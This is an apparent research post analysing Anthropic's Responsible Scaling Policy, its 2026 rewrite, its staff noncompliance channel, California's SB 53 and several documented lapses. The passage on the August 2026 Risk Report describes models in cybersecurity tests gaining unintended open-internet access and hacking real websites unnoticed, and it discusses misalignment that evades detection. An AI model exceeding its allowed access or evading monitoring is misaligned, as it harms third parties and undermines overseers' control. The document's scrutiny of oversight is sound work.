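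Hubinger's defence fairly describes the literal question he was answering. But his prediction suggests that he expected the commitments to constrain the company, and readers could reasonably have concluded from his reply that they would. The official wording also encouraged that reading. As late as version 2.2, Anthropic introduced the policy as a "public commitment", although the same document explained how to amend it.

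Karnofsky said he had mostly seen people cite this one exchange as evidence of a broken promise, and he could not recall hearing such assurances first-hand. His lack of recollection is weak evidence against Habryka's account, since employees may have spoken differently to a sceptical outsider than to a colleague who already regarded the policy as a draft.

Habryka doubted that the employees would say Anthropic had deceived them. He wrote that they were senior, had drafted the policy themselves, and had "almost certainly" taken part in the decision to change it. If so, more employees influenced the rewrite than Karnofsky identified in his account. But Habryka gave no source for their involvement, which he seems to have inferred from their seniority.

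No employee is known to have objected publicly when Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise, which is surprising if many employees did regard the policy as binding. Hubinger says the circumstances changed, and others may have changed their minds for the same reason. Some may have objected in private, or may never have taken the promise as literally as Habryka did.

Habryka did not want Anthropic to restore the old policy. He called it obviously unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, although he still believed the company should answer for breaking a promise. He wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but not because of the old policy. He thought a company that paused for that reason would look as if it had accidentally sabotaged itself and wanted to hold everyone else back. There was therefore less outside pressure to reverse the rewrite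 than the volume of criticism suggests.

### Departures

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, the month it rewrote the policy, and Jacob Coxon left in September. Neither is known to have commented publicly on a revision of the policy. The timing of Sharma's departure is not evidence that he opposed version 3.0, and a general concern about AI would not be either.

### The dispute over a risk rating

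The clearest evidence of disagreement inside Anthropic concerns its decision under the policy to raise the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in the August 2026 Risk Report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, but that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. As thezvi lays out the arguments, Anthropic first claimed that current models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. It also argued that the known forms of misalignment would cause little catastrophic harm, and that a severe form appearing across many situations would probably have been detected. It was less confident about forms that appear only in particular circumstances. It also argued that its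 safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment before it became catastrophic.

A reader could accept every step of the argument and still doubt its conclusion, because it assumes that Anthropic would notice if something went wrong. The incidents were a reason to question that assumption. Thezvi notes that in one set of cybersecurity tests, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. He strongly agreed that this kind of uncertainty justified a rating of "low", even for someone who broadly believed the individual claims.

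The information about a dispute comes from Claude's published review of part of the draft. Anthropic asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5 whether the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what the company knew. Claude took 24 minutes, acknowledged that it was a Claude model judging an assessment of Claude models, and called the section candid and largely faithful. The Next Web reports that the remark about senior people arguing on both sides of the decision also came from Claude.

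It's reasonable to believe that the disagreement was real. Anthropic had good reason to correct a false claim about its own senior staff before publishing the review, and it called the review's criticisms fair, including the criticism that part of the report was "more reassuring than the full record supports". But a model that spends 24 minutes on a company's internal records can misjudge how serious an argument was, and no participant has publicly confirmed its description, so there isn't a good basis for guessing how many people were involved or how heated the disagreement became.

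The more cautious rating prevailed, so the people who argued for it may have influenced the outcome. But the argument was about how to describe a risk in a report, and neither outcome would have changed the policy's text. No evidence links the argument to a proposal to restore an earlier commitment or cancel an amendment. "Senior people" could mean executives, including those who approve the report, so the episode does not show that ordinary employees overruled their managers.

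The episode shows how easily a disagreement can stay hidden. Without the review, readers would have known that Anthropic raised the rating despite its own arguments, but not that senior people had disagreed about it. Even the review was incomplete. Claude complained that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that it considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, and argued that the company could have published a more abstract version.

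### Why employees say so little in public

Confidentiality is the most obvious limit on what employees can say. A participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's critique complained that Anthropic's staff "aren't allowed to talk to outsiders about most details of their work". Employees can still discuss the published policy, as Hatfield-Dodds did, but the most useful evidence about their influence would be unpublished drafts, internal comments and accounts of meetings. An employee who thinks Anthropic has redacted too much from a Risk Report might have to reveal the redacted information to prove it publicly.

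Non-disparagement terms restrict criticism even when it reveals nothing confidential. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic promised not to impose such terms on employees, job candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause in an agreement could not stop anyone from disclosing that the clause existed. The promise protects an employee who wants to say that a weaker safeguard is dangerous. It less clearly protects a complaint that executives ignored objections or rushed an amendment, which might count as criticism of management instead of a safety concern. The promise also does not release anyone from a duty of confidentiality. The policy's ban on retaliation, which Hatfield-Dodds included in his list, protects people who report noncompliance but does not protect public critics in general.

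Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to avoid damaging the company, particularly after it filed in October 2026 to go public. Habryka thought that the people who had assured him about the policy were by then worth at least tens of millions of dollars each. Another critic was astonished that so few responses to the rewrite mentioned the financial interests of Anthropic's leaders, or of Karnofsky, who is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These interests are a good reason to look for independent evidence when an insider defends a revision, but they do not show that the defence is insincere. None of the employees quoted here has said that money affected what they were willing to say.

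Speaking in public also takes time and can be unpleasant. One critic of Hatfield-Dodds acknowledged that people had often yelled at him and that he was tired of these conversations, but did not think this excused Anthropic's leaders. So even employees who agree with the company may prefer to stay out of the argument. Greenblatt, an outsider, wrote that he had not published some of his specific concerns about AI companies because such criticism took him so much time, and he thought the same was probably true of others.

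Some employees may see nothing to object to. In May 2025, Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's staff tended to be too optimistic about the decisions its leaders would make, and LessWrong's users too pessimistic. He also believed that employees did not see the policy as mere public relations. Another participant expected safety standards to weaken further and thought the changes would probably feel like a series of necessary updates to the people inside. The participant who mentioned confidentiality worried that staff were isolating themselves in an institution with enormous financial incentives to conclude, for example, that rapid AI progress is inevitable. If these critics are right, better protection for people who speak out would produce fewer public objections than one might expect.

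### Whether pressure from staff works

Greenblatt doubted that ordinary employees could significantly influence high-stakes decisions by pressuring Anthropic's leaders. He thought that the policy's more subjective requirements would depend on what chief executive Dario Amodei and chief science officer Jared Kaplan considered reasonable. If the company could not meet such a requirement, he thought its leaders would still do what they judged best. They might interpret the existing wording to allow it, edit the policy in a way they could defend, or loosen it substantially and explain that competitors were taking weaker precautions. He did not expect them to break the policy's procedures openly and deliberately.

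The February 2026 rewrite fits this prediction quite well. Anthropic followed the proper procedure to loosen the policy and gave competition as a main reason. Greenblatt made the prediction nine months earlier, so it counts for more than an explanation given afterward. But it was about how leaders would behave when they could not meet a requirement, and it does not show that employees opposed the rewrite and lost.

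Greenblatt was sceptical about pressure, but he thought empirical evidence could change the leaders' views, though probably not enough to bring them fully into line with his own. Employees produce much of that evidence, because they run the tests, build the safeguards and investigate the failures. An engineer might therefore have considerable influence by showing that a control does not work, even if threatening to resign would achieve little.

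Employees may also have influenced the policy informally. An employee who persuades an executive before a proposal reaches the Board leaves no public sign of it, and the decision then looks like the executive's own. Successful persuasion would be less visible than a failed protest that ended in a resignation letter. Hatfield-Dodds offered to take good suggestions to his colleagues, which makes sense only if he thinks such conversations sometimes matter.

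But there would be just as little evidence if Anthropic's leaders listened politely and changed nothing. Karnofsky's success does not settle the question, because the policy was his job and he argued for a change that the company's leaders had their own reasons to want. A better test would be a case in which staff without that role persuaded leaders to keep a burdensome safeguard they had wanted to drop, but no such case is publicly known.

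## How the noncompliance channel works

Anthropic's noncompliance channel lets staff report, anonymously if they wish, that the company may have broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic promised the channel in the first version of the policy in September 2023 and had it running by 2024. It published the channel's rules only in December 2025 and revised them two months later. Under both versions of the rules, an employee can report a departure from the policy but cannot use the channel to contest a change to it.

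### From a promise to a published text

In 2024, Anthropic announced that it had recently given employees a way to report concerns anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Readers on LessWrong asked for details, and an Anthropic employee explained the process step by step.

The employee had forgotten the name of the internal link and had to search for it. The link led to a two-page document on what the channel covered, who could use it and what happened to a report. The document linked to a reporting platform run by an outside company. Anyone with the platform's link could use it, so staff could report from a personal device or after leaving Anthropic. They could upload documents, and they received a random password for logging in later to add information and exchange messages. The employee stopped at the empty text box to avoid filing a nuisance report.

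By default, a report went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Sam McCandlish. An employee who did not trust him to handle it could go to the Board of Directors, where Daniela Amodei was responsible for such reports. Anonymity offered little protection if only one person could have known the facts in a report, and that employee could rely only on Anthropic's commitment not to retaliate.

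In practice, the employee would have posted a concern in a Slack channel instead of using the platform. Colleagues occasionally did this when they wanted to check something, and the employee was confident that Anthropic would welcome more serious concerns there too. This account is good evidence of how the noncompliance channel was designed in 2024, but the employee had never filed a report and could not describe how Anthropic handled one.

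The rules were still private in November 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, Anthropic answered that it had a non-public policy and expected to share more soon. By December 18 it had published its "RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy". OpenAI had published its own whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public row over restrictive agreements with its staff, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

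The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, first assessed Anthropic's policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). It credited Anthropic with being the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. Anthropic was still under some pressure, because AIWI had been campaigning since July for companies to publish their policies, with more than 35 signatories, and a California law on internal reporting was about to take effect.

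Anthropic released a revised noncompliance policy to its staff in February 2026, the month it rewrote the RSP, and published it on March 24. The company said the revision expanded the reporting channels, added a way to make informal inquiries and aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the RSP. Staff could now report by email and choose among senior recipients.

### What happens to a report

The table below combines each text with the reporting clause in the RSP of its time, version 2.2 for the first text and the version 3 series for the second.

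| Step | Published December 2025 | Revised February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How staff submit a report | Through NAVEX, an outside reporting platform that allows anonymity | By email as well, anonymously or under their own names |
| Who sees it first | The RSO, or Anthropic's president if it concerns the RSO | A recipient the reporter chooses; the options include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO |
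| Whether Anthropic investigates | It must investigate reported breaches | It must investigate promptly, but informal outreach does not count as a report |
| What the Board hears | Regular updates on substantial cases and overall trends | Quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not, and prompt notice of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk |
| What the public hears | No promise to publish figures or outcomes | Anthropic "may" give public notice of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk |

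Both texts require the recipient to act on a formal report. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic promises to investigate, to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it substantiates the report, and to document the report and the findings. The recipient still has a good deal of discretion over how deeply to investigate and what counts as proportional. The clause sets no deadline and does not require Anthropic to tell the reporter the result.

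The change to the Board updates may be the most useful part of the revision. In version 2.2, Anthropic had the RSO brief directors on substantial cases, so the officer who handled a report could also decide it was too minor to mention. Directors now also hear about unsubstantiated reports, so they can ask why an investigation did not substantiate a report or notice that several staff have reported the same problem.

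But those updates cover only formal reports. A worried engineer who posted on Slack, as the employee described in 2024, would not trigger the duty to investigate, and her concern would not have to appear in the quarterly figures. Anthropic has good reason to keep informal questions separate from formal reports, because people ask more questions when doing so does not start an investigation. As a result, though, the Board may see a small and unrepresentative share of what staff worry about. James Ball, who wrote the Transformer article and has worked with many whistleblowers, observed that they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, before they try an official channel.

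Anthropic does not have to tell the public about reports made through the channel, even when it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk. In that case, it promises only to notify the Board. Outsiders also do not learn of reports that the company investigated and rejected, so they cannot judge whether it rejected them fairly.

### A breach or a change of rules

An investigator has to compare what Anthropic did with what the RSP required. A properly approved amendment therefore falls outside the noncompliance channel, no matter how many employees dislike it.

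Suppose that on May 10, 2025, an Anthropic engineer comes to believe that a colleague with authorised access and no connection to any government could steal the weights of the company's newest model. Anthropic published the channel's rules seven months later, so this example relies on the employee's 2024 description and on the RSP itself.

Version 2.1 of the RSP is in force on May 10. On a plain reading, its footnote on insiders covers this colleague, so the engineer has grounds to file a report. She describes the weakness on the reporting platform, and the report goes to the RSO. To confirm a breach, the investigator would have to answer the questions about Anthropic's compliance before version 2.2 that outsiders could not.

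The engineer probably cannot answer all of them. She may not know, for example, whether Anthropic has finished assessing the model. She should not need to, because a reporting channel would do little good if staff had to prove a breach before anyone investigated it. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in November 2025 that its whistleblowing policy protected people who reported in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if they were not certain.

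Now suppose she waits until May 15 to report, the day after version 2.2 removed her colleague from the standard's scope. He can steal the model as easily as he could on May 10, but the RSO could accept every fact in her report and correctly conclude that they did not amount to a breach.

She could still report on May 15 that Anthropic had been in breach on May 10, because changing a rule doesn't undo an earlier violation of it. Version 3.4 covers "potential noncompliance with this policy" without specifying whether that includes versions it has since replaced. Excluding them would be odd, because Anthropic could then prevent the investigation of any breach by amending the text. But even if the RSO confirmed the earlier breach, the RSP would no longer require the obvious correction, which is to stop the colleague from taking the weights.

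A report filed on May 10 could have the same problem. If the investigation was still open four days later, Anthropic would have to finish investigating whether it had complied with a requirement it had just removed. It might acknowledge that the engineer had been right but leave the weakness she reported in place.

If her complaint is that version 2.2 is a mistake, she has to make it elsewhere. She could post on Slack or write to a director. On its transparency page in July 2026, Anthropic listed two other internal routes for safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting improvements. The forum seems the natural place for her objection. Anthropic also told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy covered credible safety concerns that might not involve a violation of any specific policy. That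 coverage is wider than that of the channel Anthropic published a month later, and the statement presumably refers to internal policies it has not released.

She can object through these routes, but the RSP's duties to investigate, document and tell the Board apply only to reports of noncompliance. Her argument against version 2.2 might persuade someone, or it might get no answer.

### The RSO's double role

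If the RSO learns from a report that Anthropic does not meet a requirement, they can try to restore compliance by improving the safeguard or, because the RSO can also propose amendments, by proposing to relax the requirement. A report about weak protection against insiders could therefore lead to narrower wording in a footnote instead of better protection. There is no evidence that this happened in May 2025. Relaxing a requirement would also be reasonable in some cases, since a report may reveal that a rule is badly written.

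The RSO's power to interpret the RSP may matter even more. When the footnote changed, people at the company held two views of what the security standard required. An RSO who held the looser view could have dismissed the engineer's report on May 10 as well, arguing that the standard was never meant to stop a colleague with authorised access. The engineer would then have lost because of how the RSO interpreted the rule, and the RSO was one of the two people who could propose rewriting it.

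The practical case for sending reports to the RSO is that the officer knows the RSP, oversees the teams that carry it out and can get a fault fixed quickly. A lawyer or personnel manager might need weeks to understand a complaint about model evaluations. Transformer criticised OpenAI for running its channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Anthropic avoids that conflict of interest, but its RSO has to judge complaints about compliance while also being responsible for it.

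In the 2024 discussion, one outsider wanted a way to reach a director other than Dario or Daniela Amodei, in case the concern was about the chief executive. The Anthropic employee thought complaining to Daniela about her brother would be fine, but accepted that it might be uncomfortable and offered to suggest another director as an option. Other outsiders doubted that directors would be independent of the people who ran the company. The employee replied that personal incentives were a poor way to predict what the Board would do, and that executives ultimately answered to the Board.

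The December 2025 text did not obviously adopt that suggestion. According to AIWI, reports about the RSO, by then Jared Kaplan, went to the president, still Daniela Amodei. The revision gave staff a wider choice. No public record connects this change to the employee's suggestion, and others, including AIWI, had been asking for better channels in the meantime.

The wider choice of recipients has limits. In version 3.4, Anthropic guarantees that at least one recipient will be a Board member when a report concerns the RSO's conduct, but that director could be one of the Amodeis. Anthropic has no such rule for reports about the chief executive. The executive who does not report to the RSO may well report to the chief executive, who also proposes amendments and gives final approval to Risk Reports. An employee who thinks the RSO and the chief executive were wrong to approve a model may therefore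 have to find a Board member who took no part in the decision.

It is also unclear when a report "concerns the conduct of the RSO". The RSO approves decisions to develop or deploy models and makes sure the work has enough resources, so almost any serious breach could reflect on the RSO's conduct. On that reading, employees could take most important reports to a director. On a narrower reading, the rule covers only accusations of personal misconduct, and the engineer's report about a colleague's access would not qualify.

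Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing function could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind chose the same answer, which described the most independence of the three options. All four answers were self-reported, and it is unclear from Anthropic's how an investigator would remain independent if the Responsible Scaling Officer ran the investigation.

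Under the RSP, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer who looked at the noncompliance channel could find that the company had not investigated a particular report, or had left one out of a Board update. But the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it might not catch an investigation that followed every step and reached the wrong conclusion.

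### AIWI's questions and its request for figures

AIWI welcomed the December 2025 text but called it partial, because it covered only the RSP and left illegal conduct and other wrongdoing to unpublished Anthropic policies. AIWI found the relationship between these policies confusing. It also wanted to know the legal basis for Anthropic's statement that the law protects people who raise RSP concerns internally, and exactly which outsiders could use the channel. The text was written for employees and directors but seemed to include research partners and organisations that evaluate models.

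The question about the legal basis matters because if a company breaks its promise not to retaliate, the employee may have to show that the promise was legally binding. A right under a statute does not depend on how the company worded its policy. AIWI put off judging the quality of the protections until it had answers, so its praise was mainly for Anthropic's openness.

AIWI distinguished between publishing a policy, which it called Level 1 transparency, and publishing evidence of how the policy works, which it called Level 2. It asked whether Anthropic would release redacted information on the channel's use and outcomes. Its suggested measures included:

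- the number of reports;
- the share of reporters who stay anonymous, as a sign of how far staff trust the company;
- how often reporters suffer retaliation;
- how satisfied reporters are with the process.

Anthropic had already committed in writing to monitoring the channel and to internal and external reviews of it. AIWI believed Anthropic was the first company developing the most advanced models to make these commitments, and thought that also publishing the results would make it the first AI company to reach Level 2. AIWI noted that Anthropic had once informally shared some information about the channel's use in a review with METR, and wanted Anthropic to share such information regularly.

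AIWI cited American figures on reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, to show why internal channels need scrutiny. The whistleblower had first reported internally in 75% of successful cases and in 95% of documented retaliation cases. The second figure would be high even if retaliation were rare, because most whistleblowers start inside the company and an employer can hardly retaliate against someone it doesn't know has complained. Still, the figures show that many people who report internally later need protection.

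The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret. Zero reports in a year could mean that Anthropic had followed its policy, that staff had settled their concerns on Slack, or that nobody trusted the channel. AIWI's other measures would help distinguish these explanations, especially if Anthropic also published how many reports it substantiated and what it did about them.

Anthropic is not known to have replied publicly to the request. In version 3.4, seven months later, it promised to give the Board regular figures but did not promise to publish any. It also gave staff alternatives to the RSO, which addressed part of a more general concern about the channel.

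### What California law requires

In the 2024 discussion, an outsider asked where Anthropic's employees could take a concern serious enough for the government. The Anthropic employee in the discussion thought this was mainly a question for governments, and did not see why officials would get involved in a private organisation's voluntary commitments. California has since answered part of the question with SB 53, a law on transparency and whistleblowing at the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The governor signed it in late September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

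SB 53 requires large developers to provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's rules for AI developers. The company must update her every month on the investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

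The law also protects disclosures to the state attorney general and federal authorities, but it covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Transformer noted that this definition of covered employees was narrower than the one in SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed a year earlier, and that SB 53 set a stricter standard for what counted as protected information.

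Anthropic introduced quarterly updates to its Board within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, and they follow the same schedule as the law. SB 53 may have prompted them, although Anthropic mentioned only the new version of the RSP when it explained the revision. The reporting clause of version 3.4 does not include the law's monthly updates to people who file reports, but Anthropic may still provide them, because it handles legal requirements that differ from the RSP in separate documents.

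Anthropic could breach the RSP without breaching SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 for this, not the RSP. Anthropic describes the RSP as its voluntary policy. An employee who reports only that Anthropic missed an RSP procedure may therefore have the company's promise not to retaliate but no claim under SB 53. The law might apply if the missed procedure also created a serious danger, or if the company misled the public about how it managed catastrophic risk.

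If the engineer had made her discovery in 2026 instead of May 2025, SB 53 could have helped her where the RSP channel could not. The law's test of danger does not depend on a company's policy, so Anthropic could not remove her grounds for a report by amending a footnote. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and she would still need reason to believe that the theft of this particular model posed a specific danger on that scale. She would also need a job that the law covers. A security engineer might have one, but an engineer who merely noticed the weakness might not.

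Transformer reported that Anthropic openly supported SB 53, though it had criticised the whistleblowing provisions in SB 1047. The Information reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because they could expose trade secrets. Both accounts can be true, since a company can oppose one bill's protections and accept narrower ones in another. The Information also reported that OpenAI had updated its policy on whistleblower complaints after Anthropic took similar steps, and suggested that this could put pressure on other AI companies to follow.

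## Whether a report has ever changed an outcome

In the public records found so far, no one credits an employee's report with exposing or correcting a lapse under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic found some lapses by reviewing its own work and learned of another from an outside tip. People who compared the policy with Anthropic's public statements alleged two more. The table leaves out the possible breach before May 14, 2025, because the case for it rests mostly on timing.

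| What happened | How it came to light | What followed | Does Anthropic credit a staff report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four shortfalls in testing during the policy's first year | Anthropic's own review, published in October 2024 | Better tracking of weak tests; looser or clearer rules for the rest | No |
| Alleged: people at cloud companies could steal the model weights | A critic's public post | An argument with an Anthropic employee, without a finding | No |
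| Alleged: partners received Mythos Preview before Anthropic published a required discussion | Readers compared the policy with the launch documents | No known reply from Anthropic | No |
| Filters against biological weapons were off on contractor platforms for eleven months | Press accounts do not explain this | A search of old transcripts; a higher risk rating for February | None reported |
| Contractors misused an API key | A tip from outside Anthropic | Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes | No |
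| Models hacked real websites during cybersecurity tests | A review of records, prompted by events at OpenAI | More monitoring; questions from Congress | None known |

The policy has no threshold for cyber operations, so the hacking incidents may not be lapses under it. This section includes them because a member of Congress has asked whether anyone warned Anthropic beforehand.

### The shortfalls of October 2024

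When Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy, it reviewed how well it had followed that version and admitted four shortfalls:

- It completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy, but did not update the policy. The text was ambiguous about whether it had to.
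- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
- In one area of risk, it had not designed its evaluations to establish the required sixfold buffer.

The weak techniques were probably the most serious problem, because they can make a model look safer than it is. The tests lacked chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, in which a model makes several attempts and the tester counts the best. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, ten independent attempts will include at least one success about 65% of the time. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models substantially, and judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

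Anthropic's remedies for three of the four included changes to the rules. It lengthened the testing interval to six months, resolved the ambiguity about replacing tests, and noted in the new policy that its techniques could not yet predict a buffer with confidence. For the weak techniques, it described only a change to its own practice, which was to start tracking the gaps systematically. Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed a more flexible policy and a better process for tracking compliance.

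A company can reasonably loosen a rule it has failed to meet. A three-day delay does little harm, and Anthropic said the extra time had improved the tests. But Anthropic could also loosen a rule after a more serious lapse, so an employee who reports one cannot assume that the company will respond by meeting the requirement.

Anthropic said its internal Capability Report had already disclosed the weak techniques, so employees had recorded the problem before the company made it public. They did so as part of the ordinary assessment procedure, not through a noncompliance report. Someone may also have complained about the late tests or the missing buffer, but Anthropic did not mention any complaint.

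### Data-centre staff and the word "insider"

While version 2.2 was in force, Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong that Anthropic was probably not meeting the ASL-3 Security Standard. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have data centres that process Anthropic's model weights. Habryka thought many senior people at such companies could probably extract the weights without much trouble, especially by using their authority to get around supervision.

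The standard required strong protection against corporate espionage teams but excluded "sophisticated insiders", people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. If a data-centre executive counts as a sophisticated insider, Anthropic did not have to protect the weights from her.

An Anthropic employee who replied to Habryka read the definition that way. Habryka thought "insider" meant Anthropic's own staff, since the footnote qualifies the words "internal employees". After asking between five and fifteen people, many with some background in cybersecurity, he was confident that the employee's reading was unusual. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, but estimated that it covered 2,000 to 3,000 on the employee's reading.

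The employee doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. But the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* weights, and a technician who services a server may have access to the machine without any authority to handle what is on it. The employee then acknowledged having had authorised access to the weights in mind, and did not know, "even after asking around", why Anthropic had worded the definition differently. Outsiders do not know who proposed the footnote, which is unsurprising if someone defending it could not learn the reason for its wording from colleagues.

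The employee's clarification also strengthened Habryka's allegation, because if the exclusion covers only people with authorised access, Anthropic still had to protect the weights from everyone else who could reach the machines. Habryka concluded that the company was in violation. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against those people and broadly met both the letter and the spirit of the standard, but added that the decision was not theirs and that they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security.

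Much therefore depends on how hard it is to steal weights from a cloud data centre. Another participant argued that physical access to a machine does not necessarily let someone read its memory, and pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed so that no Amazon employee can read customers' data. NCC Group, an outside security firm, had examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim.

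Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating its protections. He thought a moderately sophisticated team with such access to a typical rack could extract the weights unencrypted. He also cited an Anthropic paper on what data centres would need to resist physical tampering, and took it to imply that current ones fall short. Neither side showed that anyone had stolen weights this way, or that Anthropic's arrangements would stop an attempt. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to document how it would meet the standard in a partner's environment. That document would be better evidence than this exchange, but it is not known to be public.

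The employee also argued that, for models at this level, the main concern was individuals or small groups of terrorists, and that keeping out most opportunistic attackers would contain the threat. Habryka thought this was a reasonable view of the danger. But in version 2.2, the lower ASL-2 standard was the one that aimed to stop most opportunistic attackers. Someone who thought ASL-2 security was enough might see little harm in a gap in ASL-3 security, although the policy would still have required Anthropic to close it.

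At the end of the exchange, Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had met its commitment, though he was unsure how to settle the question. By then he had lowered his estimate of how many outsiders had both motive and opportunity to hundreds, or perhaps only tens. The employee promised to argue internally for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. That version was the February 2026 rewrite, which replaced the scheme the footnote belonged to. No public evidence connects the rewrite to this exchange, and Anthropic has not published a finding on whether it complied.

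### The discussion of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable for general release. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on LessWrong, argued that the company had probably broken its new policy by giving partners the model before publishing a required analysis.

Version 3.0 created two duties of this kind. If Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed the report's analysis. It also had to do so within 30 days of determining that a model it used internally posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

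The relevant events took place over six weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 24 | Version 3.0 takes effect; Anthropic makes an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff |
| Several weeks before April 7 | Some outside partners begin using the model |
| April 2 | Version 3.1 changes the wording of the duty on internal models |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and publishes its analysis |

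The author thought the case about outside partners was stronger. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, it also extended access to more than 40 other organisations. In the system card published that day, it cited the duty that applies when it releases a significantly more capable model, and wrote that Mythos Preview was one. This suggests that Anthropic regarded the launch as a public deployment. The author saw no principled reason why the partners' earlier access should not count as public too, if the limited access on April 7 did. Those partners included some of the world's largest software companies, where a misaligned model could do a great deal of damage.

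One commenter thought "publicly deploy" naturally meant that the public could use the model, which it still could not. Anthropic had said in the system card that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available and was providing it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The commenter suspected that the passage citing the duty came from an earlier system card, or from a draft written when Anthropic still planned a wider release.

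That explanation is plausible, and it would mean Anthropic published the discussion voluntarily. But it leaves a gap in the policy, because a model shared with dozens of companies would count as neither public nor internal. Another commenter was tired of Anthropic implying a commitment and then retreating to a narrower reading when someone complained. The policy did not define public deployment, so the evidence supports a reasonable suspicion of a breach but not a firm finding.

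The case about internal use is weaker. The 30 days started when Anthropic *determined* that the model posed significant additional risks, and the policy didn't say how soon it had to make that determination. By the author's count, Anthropic would have missed the 30-day deadline only if it had made the determination by March 8. Anthropic described the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which leaves open whether the increase was significant. When the author asked Claude Opus 4.6, its answer was that the case for including the model was strong. The author was less sure, and wanted Anthropic to be required to make the determination before it starts using a model internally.

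Other readers asked whether the February Risk Report should have covered Mythos Preview. The report apparently came out on February 24, the same day staff got access to the model, so the order of the two events might matter. One reader doubted that Anthropic had arranged this to keep the model out of the report, because giving staff access a day later would have done that more clearly.

The author did not think the missing discussion added much to the danger from AI, but worried that a company unable to follow a simple checklist might also fail at harder judgements made under more pressure. Anthropic is not known to have replied publicly to the allegation. When Anthropic changed the rules on such discussions in version 3.3, seven weeks after the announcement, it did not mention the dispute on its policy page.

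None of these arguments required inside information. The author and others noticed the problem by reading published documents, and Claude Opus pointed out partners' earlier access while the author was drafting the post. An employee who knew when each partner got access and when Anthropic assessed the risk could have filed a much better-informed report. If anyone did, the result is not public.

### Eleven months without the filters

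The best-documented lapse involves the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first released a model with these classifiers in May 2025. The Next Web, citing the August 2026 Risk Report, reports that they did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test models, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated some 133 million exchanges.

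The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking of dangerous answers and the logging, so flagged exchanges never reached reviewers. Anthropic's October 2024 plans had described four layers of protection: access controls, real-time filters, later monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks. On these platforms, one setting had disabled the real-time filters and the records that later monitoring would have needed.

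The access controls were also weak. In those non-binding plans, Anthropic had intended to vet partners who needed reduced safeguards, checking their trustworthiness and the purpose of their work. Here outside vendors did the vetting, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic found that many could not screen out even less capable would-be attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, and that a job in red-teaming, which involves deliberately trying to get harmful answers, would have been enough to gain access.

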